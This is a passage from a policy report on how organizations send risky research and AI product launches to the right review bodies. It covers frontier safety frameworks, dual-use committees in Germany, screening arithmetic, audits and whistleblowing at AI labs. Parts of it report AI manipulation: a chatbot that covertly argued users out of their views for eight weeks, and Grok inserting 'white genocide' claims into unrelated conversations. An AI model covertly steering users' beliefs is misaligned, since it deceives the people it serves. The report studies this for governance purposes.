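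Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal, although others praised the new framework for its clearer categories. thezvi agreed that society has to respond to many kinds of persuasion but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility for a model at the old top threshold.

Google took the opposite approach five months later, when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for this (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

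Google DeepMind (2026) describes tests on human volunteers. Researchers record the volunteers' attitudes, then randomly assign them to a comparison without AI or to a model that steers them, explicitly or not. Afterwards, the researchers measure what the volunteers believe and do. They also measure how often a model tries to manipulate people and whether it succeeds. Google DeepMind calls the new level exploratory.

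OpenAI's legal framework of May 2026 again lists harmful manipulation as a risk, including election interference and covert influence campaigns. Europe's code of practice is probably why it returned, since the framework lists the same four risks as METR's template, which draws on a draft of the code. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks, but it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after launch to testing before it.

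### Does manipulation meet OpenAI's five criteria?

Two experiments from 2026 help test OpenAI's reasoning, although both came after its decision. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message and rated it again. AI shifted their ratings by 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser by about 7 pence.

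Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied AI persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks before the experiment started. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert version shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, which would be about 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no vote.

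The IRBs at Yale and Columbia judged this study exempt. That may well have been correct, since participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasion. But even a full review would not have considered whether someone could use the findings to design better covert persuasion, because that is a long-range effect of applying the knowledge.

OpenAI's criteria require a plausible route to severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. Suppose a vaccine lowers each person's risk of death in an epidemic by 0.3 percentage points. Persuading a million people to refuse it would cause about 3,000 deaths. If each open conversation raised the chance of refusal by 21 percentage points, this would take about 5 million conversations. If covert persuasion raised it by 1 point per user, it would have to reach 100 million people, a fifth of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025.

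These figures are probably too pessimistic. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few people have firm views on it, and views on vaccines are harder to change. Survey answers are also easier to change than behavior, and the 1-point estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Still, the example seems to meet the criteria for plausibility and severity, because a very small effect can matter when one company's product reaches hundreds of millions of people.

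Whether the danger is new depends on the kind of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their canvassers £140 an hour, and a typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes, so 5 million conversations would cost about £160 million in wages. In 2021, a government could afford this but a small extremist group could not. Cost and who could do the harm both matter under OpenAI's criterion, so open persuasion by AI probably meets it. Covert persuasion may not, because its measured effect was about the same as that of ordinary campaign advertising.

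Persuasion is easy to measure, but OpenAI requires a test that closely tracks the potential for severe harm. In a separate survey experiment, the two models behind Velez and colleagues' chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a single conversation. When the same models argued covertly in everyday use, the effect was about a twentieth as large. A test before launch would therefore have shown that the models were very persuasive, but not how little they would persuade people in practice.

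The harm also has to be immediate or impossible to remedy. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. People can change their minds back, and a company can correct a chatbot. But an election or an epidemic may be over by then, and what people did before they changed their minds back can have permanent results.

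OpenAI can therefore make a reasonable case that persuasion fails the measurement criterion, and a weaker case that it fails the last criterion. The danger could be large even if both arguments are correct. OpenAI also applies its criteria somewhat flexibly, since it tracks AI self-improvement, which, like persuasion, does not directly kill anyone. It still covers some manipulation, because its research category for long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access).

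### The case for each company's choice

The best argument for OpenAI's approach is that the harm depends on what happens after launch. In the experiment on covert persuasion, only a third of the treated participants had encountered an argument about basic income after five weeks. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. By the end of the eight weeks, 60% had encountered such an argument. No test of the underlying model would have predicted that increase.

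OpenAI's routing has the same problem. A product team would probably regard suggested topics on a home page as a minor feature. Because persuasion is not a Tracked Category, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would have no reason to see the change, even if it nearly doubled the number of people the chatbot tried to persuade. Message length is another example. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to the length and speed of human messages, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared, so a decision about answer length could affect persuasion more than a new model does.

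Another weakness of monitoring is that OpenAI's investigators look mainly for customers who misuse its products, and are less well placed to object if their own employer tells the chatbot to favor a policy. Velez and colleagues mention that in May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. That change was easy to notice, but a subtler one might not be. Participants in the experiment did rate the covert chatbot as slightly more biased, though, and outside auditors could compare a chatbot's answers over time.

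An advantage of Google's approach is that someone must consider manipulation before a new frontier model's first general release. If a future model turns out to be far more persuasive, Google already has a threshold and a process for responding. This is useful because the effects are small today but may grow. The covert chatbot was given only restrained instructions, and a company could also train a model specifically to persuade.

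Google's threshold is vague, and it is in the part of the framework on misuse by outsiders, so it does not obviously cover Google's own decisions. Manipulation also has no Tracked Capability Level. If a model helped criminals defraud thousands of pensioners, the harm might not count as severe. The framework would then require nothing specific about manipulation, and Google's ordinary safety teams would have to deal with the problem.

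Google's choice seems better for routing concerns because it gives someone the job of looking for the harm, while OpenAI's emphasis on monitoring seems better for finding it because persuasion depends so much on how people use a product. A company could do both, and OpenAI's legal framework nearly does, but without a threshold it is unclear what finding would make the company delay a launch.

### Harms that add up

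Review bodies usually consider one project or product at a time, which makes them bad at noticing harm that accumulates. If a chatbot with 500 million users gave slightly bad medical advice that raised each user's yearly risk of death by one in a million, it would cause about 500 deaths a year. The limit of 50 deaths in OpenAI's legal framework applies to a single incident, and here each incident would kill one person. The ordinary safety team would see at most a few unconnected complaints.

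Most writing on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse, describes a decisive catastrophe, such as a superintelligent AI suddenly taking control. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts this with an accumulative catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a collapse.

The paper illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and propaganda have destroyed trust in public information, hackers exploit insecure household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people don't believe official instructions, and governments are too divided to cooperate. Each of the problems that existed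 before the attack would have looked like an ordinary social or ethical concern.

Risks that each fall below a threshold can together exceed it. If 200 products each add an independent 0.05% chance of a major blackout, none exceeds a 1% limit, but together they create a chance of about 9.5% (1 − 0.9995^200). Kasirzadeh is concerned about a worse case, in which the harms reinforce each other. Distrust makes a blackout harder to manage, and the blackout increases distrust.

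One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That example supports the claim that shocks spread, but most of those economies recovered, which weakens the conclusion. Another objection is that nobody could predict such a complicated process. Kasirzadeh answers that complexity is a reason to monitor it, and calls for simulations and early warning signs. The paper gives no probability or critical threshold, so it supports studying the danger more than acting on a particular estimate.

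The more practical objection for organizations is that a catastrophic risk body would lose focus. Almost any AI product could slightly weaken trust, employment or privacy. If that were enough for a referral, the body would have to review nearly every launch, and specialists in pandemics would spend their time on job losses and biased hiring software. With a wider intake, reviewers may catch fewer of the worst cases, as the earlier example of a committee with 100 places showed. OpenAI defends its high bar for severe harm on similar grounds.

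This is a good argument against sending everything to one committee, but Kasirzadeh does not propose that. The paper recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, along with separate bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. But a company sees only its own products. OpenAI, for example, could count the complaints about its medical advice but could not measure the combined effect of every chatbot on public trust.

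Kasirzadeh also argues that treating social and existential risks as separate subjects is a mistake. That may be true of research into how the risks develop, but it doesn't mean the same people should review both, because connected dangers can require different expertise. Routing depends on whether anyone has the job of passing information between the two groups of reviewers.

### Do intermediate categories help?

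An intermediate category closes a gap only if someone must act when a project falls into it. Some existing categories meet this test better than others.

| Category | What it triggers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Potential DGOF research | Local and national review before federal funding | Private and purely computational work |
| Google's Tracked Capability Levels | An assessment of the remaining risk | Manipulation, which has only a Critical level |
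| OpenAI's Research Categories | Further study and periodic reports to the SAG | Most have no threshold that would delay a launch |
| Manipulation in OpenAI's legal framework | Mainly monitoring after launch | No risk tiers |

The first two categories partly cover risks that fall between the two reviews, while the last two mostly just identify such risks. Identifying them is still somewhat useful, because staff who study a danger may develop the test that OpenAI's criteria require, and Google has left open adding tracked levels for other risks. But an employee who sees manipulation on a list may be reassured too early, assuming that a committee is reviewing it.

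How well a category works also depends on the people who apply it. An outside appraisal, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels as an improvement but criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

These categories do little to address small harms that add up across projects or models, because each category applies to one project or model at a time. OpenAI's comparison of its models with the tools available in 2021 partly addresses this, but it covers one capability at a time and misses the combined effect of small harms that differ in kind or come from different companies.

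## Which arrangements reduce routing errors?

An organization can try to reduce routing errors by merging its committees, changing who does the sorting, adding a second screener, checking projects that nobody referred, or giving other people a way to object. Most of these reduce under-referral but increase over-referral, and researchers have tested very few of them.

### One committee or two?

If one committee handled both kinds of review, nobody would have to choose where to send a concern. Germany has tried both separate and combined committees. In 2014, the German Research Foundation (DFG) and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, recommended that research institutions set up committees to advise on "security-relevant research", meaning work that someone could misuse to harm people, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. Two years later, their joint committee suggested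 that an institution could instead add this role to its existing research ethics committee.

In 2014, the German Ethics Council, which advises parliament and the government, proposed stricter rules, including a legal definition of dual use research of concern and a duty to consult a national commission. Several of its members also wanted a federal authority to approve such research.

Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, objected to having ethics committees review dual-use research. A German ethics committee usually includes a lawyer, a medical ethicist and three clinicians, who can judge the risk to a patient but not what a terrorist might do with the results. The committees had no established links to security agencies, which might not share secrets with them. Salloch also argued that professional ethics mainly governs the members of a profession, while the danger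 comes mostly from people outside it, and that scientists have an interest in seeing research go ahead. The bioethicist David Resnik, whom Salloch cites, had already argued that ethics committees should concentrate on protecting participants and leave dual-use review to separate committees.

Only the point about expertise supports creating a second committee. A specialist panel at the same university would also consist of scientists who want research to go ahead, and it would have no more authority over outsiders. Salloch proposed adding laws and state oversight to self-regulation.

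German institutions have since adopted both models. At least 122 committees now advise more than 300 institutions, according to Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024), in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*. About 57% of the institutions use a committee that deals mainly with security-relevant research, 38% use an ethics committee that has taken on this work, and 5% use a general research committee.

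In four surveys covering 2016 to 2023, these committees reported at least 124 cases and advised outright against nine. After an earlier count of 94 cases and seven negative votes, an announcement carried by Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, said the approach had proved itself. The figures are weak support for that because they leave out projects that researchers should have submitted but didn't.

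The survey for 2022 and 2023 covered 59 of the committees. Only 11 reported advising on any projects, with at least 30 projects in total. Across all 59, that is about one case per committee every four years, which gives members very little practice. The people responsible for the committees rated their committee's visibility within the institution at under 50% on average, and a committee that researchers have never heard of will get few referrals, however good its members are.

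Some of the advice concerned catastrophic risk. Committees asked to see risky results on potentially pandemic pathogens before publication, and sometimes recommended a higher biosafety level than the state authority had specified. But the two projects they rejected outright both raised concerns about military partners.

Salloch's worry about expertise has some support. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert note that the application forms of traditional ethics committees still focus mainly on participants' welfare, even where the committees now have a wider job. A virologist could fill in such a form without mentioning how someone else might misuse the results. Nobody seems to have compared how many dangerous projects the two kinds of committee miss, although Germany would be a good place for such a study.

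As a compromise, the University of Mannheim has its ethics committee also handle security-relevant research, but adds two members with the right expertise for those cases. Researchers need to know only one committee to contact. Someone still has to decide when to call in the extra members, but that person has at least read the application and did not write it.

Zhang (2026), in *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, proposes putting standard dual-use questions on both ethics and biosafety application forms, with a national panel to advise on hard cases. This would be cheap and would reach scientists who would never think of contacting a dual-use committee. Zhang acknowledges that the recommendations are not empirically validated, but classifies this one as "consensus-based". The two sources cited for this are the 2024 US policy, which never took effect as planned,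 and Salloch, who doubted that ethics committees should do this work.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because an ethics committee can ask a question without judging the answer. Its staff don't need to know much about bioterrorism if they forward every "yes" to specialists. The questions alone may have little effect, though, since the students in Greene and colleagues' study gave the same average ratings after working through a similar list.

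A single committee for AI is also vulnerable to a lack of expertise. *RAI Risk Committee*, a guide from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes one body that reviews all of an organization's AI projects. The guide warns that an organization without enough knowledge of responsible AI may have to rely on traditional risk managers. It also recommends at least one outside member to counter bias.

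### Who should do the first sorting?

A project's author knows the most about it and has the strongest reason to want a quick answer. A neutral intake office has no stake in a particular grant or launch, though its staff may still want to keep their colleagues happy. At ten minutes per file, 10,000 files would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for one person. The office's main weakness is that its staff usually know only what the author has written down.

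Software applies the same rules to everyone, so a gap in its questions will let the same kind of dangerous project through every time until somebody finds the gap. A human reader might notice something odd that the form didn't ask about. Once the gap is found, though, software can rescreen every old file overnight, which no office could do. The best-tested example is the online tool for IRB exemptions, which usually agreed with the boards but set aside about half of all cases.

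Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond of NPR reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) that Meta intended to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. Until then, human reviewers had usually considered the risks of a new feature before it reached users. Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them before launch.

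Meta wanted to release products faster and reserve its human experts for new and complicated problems. It told NPR it was automating only low-risk decisions and would audit the results. But internal documents showed it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. A former executive warned that faster launches with less scrutiny would increase risks. Zvika Krieger, who used to run responsible innovation at Meta, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that self-assessments had sometimes turned into box-checking that missed significant risks.

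Meta's reason for automating has some merit, because reviewers who spend most of their week on trivial changes have less time for dangerous ones. But the software relies on the product team's answers, so it can miss the same risks as a system that lets the author decide. The plan works only if the software correctly identifies the roughly 10% of cases that need human review. Meta doesn't seem to have published how often its audits reverse an automated decision, which would be the most useful figure for an organization considering the same approach.

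### Should two people screen each project?

A second screener can make either error rarer, depending on what happens when the two screeners disagree. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, compares organizations where any one of several people can approve a project with hierarchies where everyone must approve it. The first kind accepts more good projects but also more bad ones.

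Suppose two screeners each miss 10% of dangerous projects and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. If either can refer a project, a dangerous one goes unreferred only when both miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But a harmless one is referred whenever at least one screener flags it, so false alarms rise to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. If both must agree to refer a project, misses rise to 1 − 0.9² = 19% and false alarms fall to 0.05² = 0.25%.

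The table applies these rates to the earlier example of 10,000 projects, 10 of them dangerous, with a needless referral costing $20,000. The last two columns use different values for the benefit of a justified referral.

| Rule | Dangerous projects referred | Needless referrals | Net saving at $20 million each | Net saving at $1 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screener | 9 | About 500 | $170 million | −$1 million |
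| Either can refer | 9.9 | About 974 | $179 million | −$10 million |
| Both must agree | 8.1 | About 25 | $162 million | $8 million |

If the second screener costs $100 per project, each two-person rule saves about $1 million less. Letting either screener refer a project is the best rule when catching a dangerous project is worth $20 million, and the worst when it is worth $1 million. An organization that expects a catastrophe to be very costly should therefore let one worried person send a project to review, even if a colleague disagrees.

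DFG and Leopoldina's *Leitfaden für die Arbeit der Kommissionen für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung*, a guide for the German committees, includes a model statute with a strong version of this rule. The chair makes a first assessment, normally within two weeks. The committee, or the chair and two other members, can then clear the project early only if they are unanimous. Otherwise the project goes to a full review. With three independent screeners who have the error rates above, requiring unanimity would reduce misses to 0.1% and raise false alarms to about 14%.

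These gains shrink or disappear if the screeners make the same mistakes. For example, a form might have no question about changes in which species a virus can infect. If this omission hides the danger in 8% of dangerous projects, both screeners will miss all of those. Even if their other mistakes are independent, together they will miss about 8% of dangerous projects, not 1%. If the form causes all the misses, the second screener catches no additional dangerous projects and still adds false alarms.

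The second screener therefore needs different information more than different training. One could read the form while the other talks to the researcher, or reads the full grant proposal and the list of organisms in the laboratory. The US system partly lacks this independence, because a funding agency that checks a negative attestation relies mostly on the applicant's own description. At an AI company, one screener could read the product team's launch summary while the other directly examines changes to the model and its permissions.

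### Reading the files that nobody referred

Auditing cleared projects takes less work than the either-can-refer rule because the second screener reads only some of the files. In the same example, the first screener clears about 9,490 projects, one of them dangerous. Auditing 25% of these, the most that the 2026 US policy allows in a year, would mean reading about 2,370 files and would find the dangerous project in one year out of four. The years without a finding would probably lead someone to suggest abolishing the audit.

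The audit could still be worthwhile. At $100 per file, the reading costs about $240,000. If the auditor also wrongly flags 5% of harmless projects, about 119 needless reviews add $2.4 million. A 25% chance of saving $20 million is worth $5 million, more than the total cost of about $2.6 million. The audit would no longer pay for itself if catching a dangerous project were worth less than about $10 million. This assumes that the auditor recognizes the missed project, which again requires more than rereading the same form.

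Targeted sampling would be more efficient if the organization had some idea where its mistakes were. Suppose 1,000 of the cleared projects involve disease-causing organisms, and there is an 80% chance that the missed project is among them. Auditors who read only those 1,000 files would have an 80% chance of finding it, with less than half the work. They should still read some random files from the rest, because the first screen was also likely to miss a dangerous project that nobody thought to target.

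Audits can also change how people answer. If the panel audits a quarter of negative attestations, a scientist who signs one a year has a 68% chance of being audited at least once in four years (1 − 0.75⁴). Given the penalties, that should discourage dishonest or careless answers. It will do little to change the answers of honest scientists who don't see the danger, and it may lead cautious ones to refer harmless work to protect themselves. Without a required minimum, the panel might also do too few audits to deter many people.

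### Appeals, shared members and a duty to refer

Appeals mainly correct over-referral, because a researcher whose dangerous project went through without review has no reason to appeal. For appeals to reduce under-referral, an organization would have to let somebody else file them, such as a committee member, a laboratory technician or an engineer on another team.

Shared members, such as biosafety committee members who also sit on the IRE, can recognize a concern that belongs to the other committee. Sharing members requires little beyond their time, but if the same few people sit on every committee, all the committees will miss any danger that those people haven't thought of.

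A duty to refer may be the easiest change to make. An IRB may not count long-range effects as a risk, but its institution could still require it to forward a worrying protocol without evaluating the danger. DFG and Leopoldina recommend something similar. Under their model statute, when it is unclear which of two committees is responsible, the security committee contacts the other to agree on who should take the case. The security committee can also open a case itself if it hears about a project that nobody submitted. But its final opinion doesn't bind the researcher, so a correct referral may still not stop dangerous work.

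Funders can enforce such a duty. In some calls for proposals on the bioeconomy and quantum technology, Germany's research ministry has required applicants to involve their institution's security committee, if one exists.

### How staff can report a missed review

A reporting channel helps when a project has gone to the wrong review and an employee notices. Its value depends on whether employees know about it, trust it and have legal protection when they use it.

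In *AI Companies*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, rated six companies. All six disclosed that they had a whistleblowing policy, but only OpenAI had published one, after an outcry over agreements that stopped former employees from criticizing the company. None published figures on how many reports it received or what happened to them. Anthropic has since published a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework. AIWI points out that this policy does not cover all misconduct. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies that were not public.

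Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). But Google's code of conduct, which covers employees and the extended workforce, lists reporting channels and promises no retaliation.

| Company | What outsiders can read | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its policy on raising concerns | Figures on reports and outcomes |
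| Anthropic | Its policy on breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Its policies on other misconduct, and outcomes |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | A policy of its own, and outcomes |
| Meta, xAI and Mistral | That a policy exists, at the time of AIWI's rating | The policy itself, and outcomes |

A company's private policy may be better than its public one. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), at least four companies said they protect people who report in good faith without being certain, though this is self-reported. AIWI's *AI labs’ internal channels*, which reviewed seven companies, found that the channels differ widely in what they cover, how they protect people from retaliation and how independent the reviewers are.

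Since the start of 2026, California has required some companies to have an anonymous channel for reporting concerns, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the company must update the person who made the report every month and its board every quarter. This prevents a middle manager from quietly burying a concern. The requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to qualify.

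The law's protection for employees who report violations may be its most useful part for reducing routing errors. A large developer breaks the law if it does not follow its own published safety framework, so any employee who reasonably believes that a launch skipped a review required by the framework can tell the authorities and be legally protected from retaliation.

The protection is much narrower when the company has followed its framework and the danger lies elsewhere. The law protects employees who report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law only if they are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it is unclear exactly who qualifies. The risk must also exceed the law's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Contractors have no protection, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behavior. The state can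 fine the company at most $10,000 for retaliation, a trivial amount for its size, though an employee can also sue for damages.

An employee may also use the anonymous channel in good faith but lack the "reasonable cause" that the law requires for protection from retaliation. If the company identifies the employee, they may have no claim under this part of the law. The Institute for Law & AI contrasts the high threshold for catastrophic risk with New York's existing law, which can cover significant harm to even one person.

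An employee who is unsure whether a concern is ordinary or catastrophic has to decide alone where to report it, and risks their job in doing so. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to those concerns and gave another reason, which she denies. Child safety would usually fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, so her protection would depend on whether she had reported something illegal. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that more recent firings at OpenAI show the danger of relying on companies to do so.

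Laws cannot easily make employees trust a reporting system. Many of the current and former AI workers AIWI interviewed did not know or understand their company's system, and some suspected that a report would be useless or even a trap. They may be more distrustful than their colleagues, since they were willing to talk to a whistleblowing charity. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees about internal channels.

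German universities offer weaker protection for anonymity. Under the DFG and Leopoldina's model statute, a security committee must protect an informant's legitimate interests as far as a fair procedure allows, but it does not have to follow up anonymous tips. This probably reduces malicious complaints, but a doctoral student worried about a supervisor's experiment may have to give their name before anyone will look into it.

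### Which arrangements have been tested?

The best evidence is for software that sorts IRB studies, but it only measures the software's agreement with a board, which may itself be wrong. For reporting channels, AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US companies. It found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. Good management might explain both the reporting and the better outcomes, and few of the reports can have concerned catastrophes.

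| Arrangement | Error it mainly reduces | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One committee with specialists on call | Under-referral | Heavier workload for the ethics committee | Used in Germany, no known error rates |
| Dual-use questions on ordinary forms | Under-referral | False alarms | Proposed |
| Neutral intake office | Under-referral by authors with a stake in the answer | Staff time | No known test for catastrophic risk |
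| Automated sorting | Over-referral and inconsistency | Repeats its own mistakes | Tested for IRB exemptions |
| Either of two screeners can refer | Under-referral | Nearly twice as many needless referrals | Calculation |
| Both screeners must agree | Over-referral | Nearly twice as many misses | Calculation |
| Audit of cleared projects | Under-referral | Many files for each mistake found | Authorized in the US, no published results |
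| Staff reporting channel | Under-referral | Risk to the person who reports | Correlations from other industries |

Organizations could test most of these arrangements without waiting for a disaster. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether operators notice them. A university could do the same with invented project applications, and an AI company with invented launch requests. If a screen caught 90 of 100 planted cases, its true detection rate for similar cases would probably be between about 83% and 94%. Running such a test is far easier than checking 30,000 cleared projects for a rare mistake.

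Experts disagree about borderline cases, so the planted cases would have to be clearly dangerous. Those are easier to catch, so the test would make the screen look better than it is. It could still compare two arrangements fairly if both sorted the same cases.
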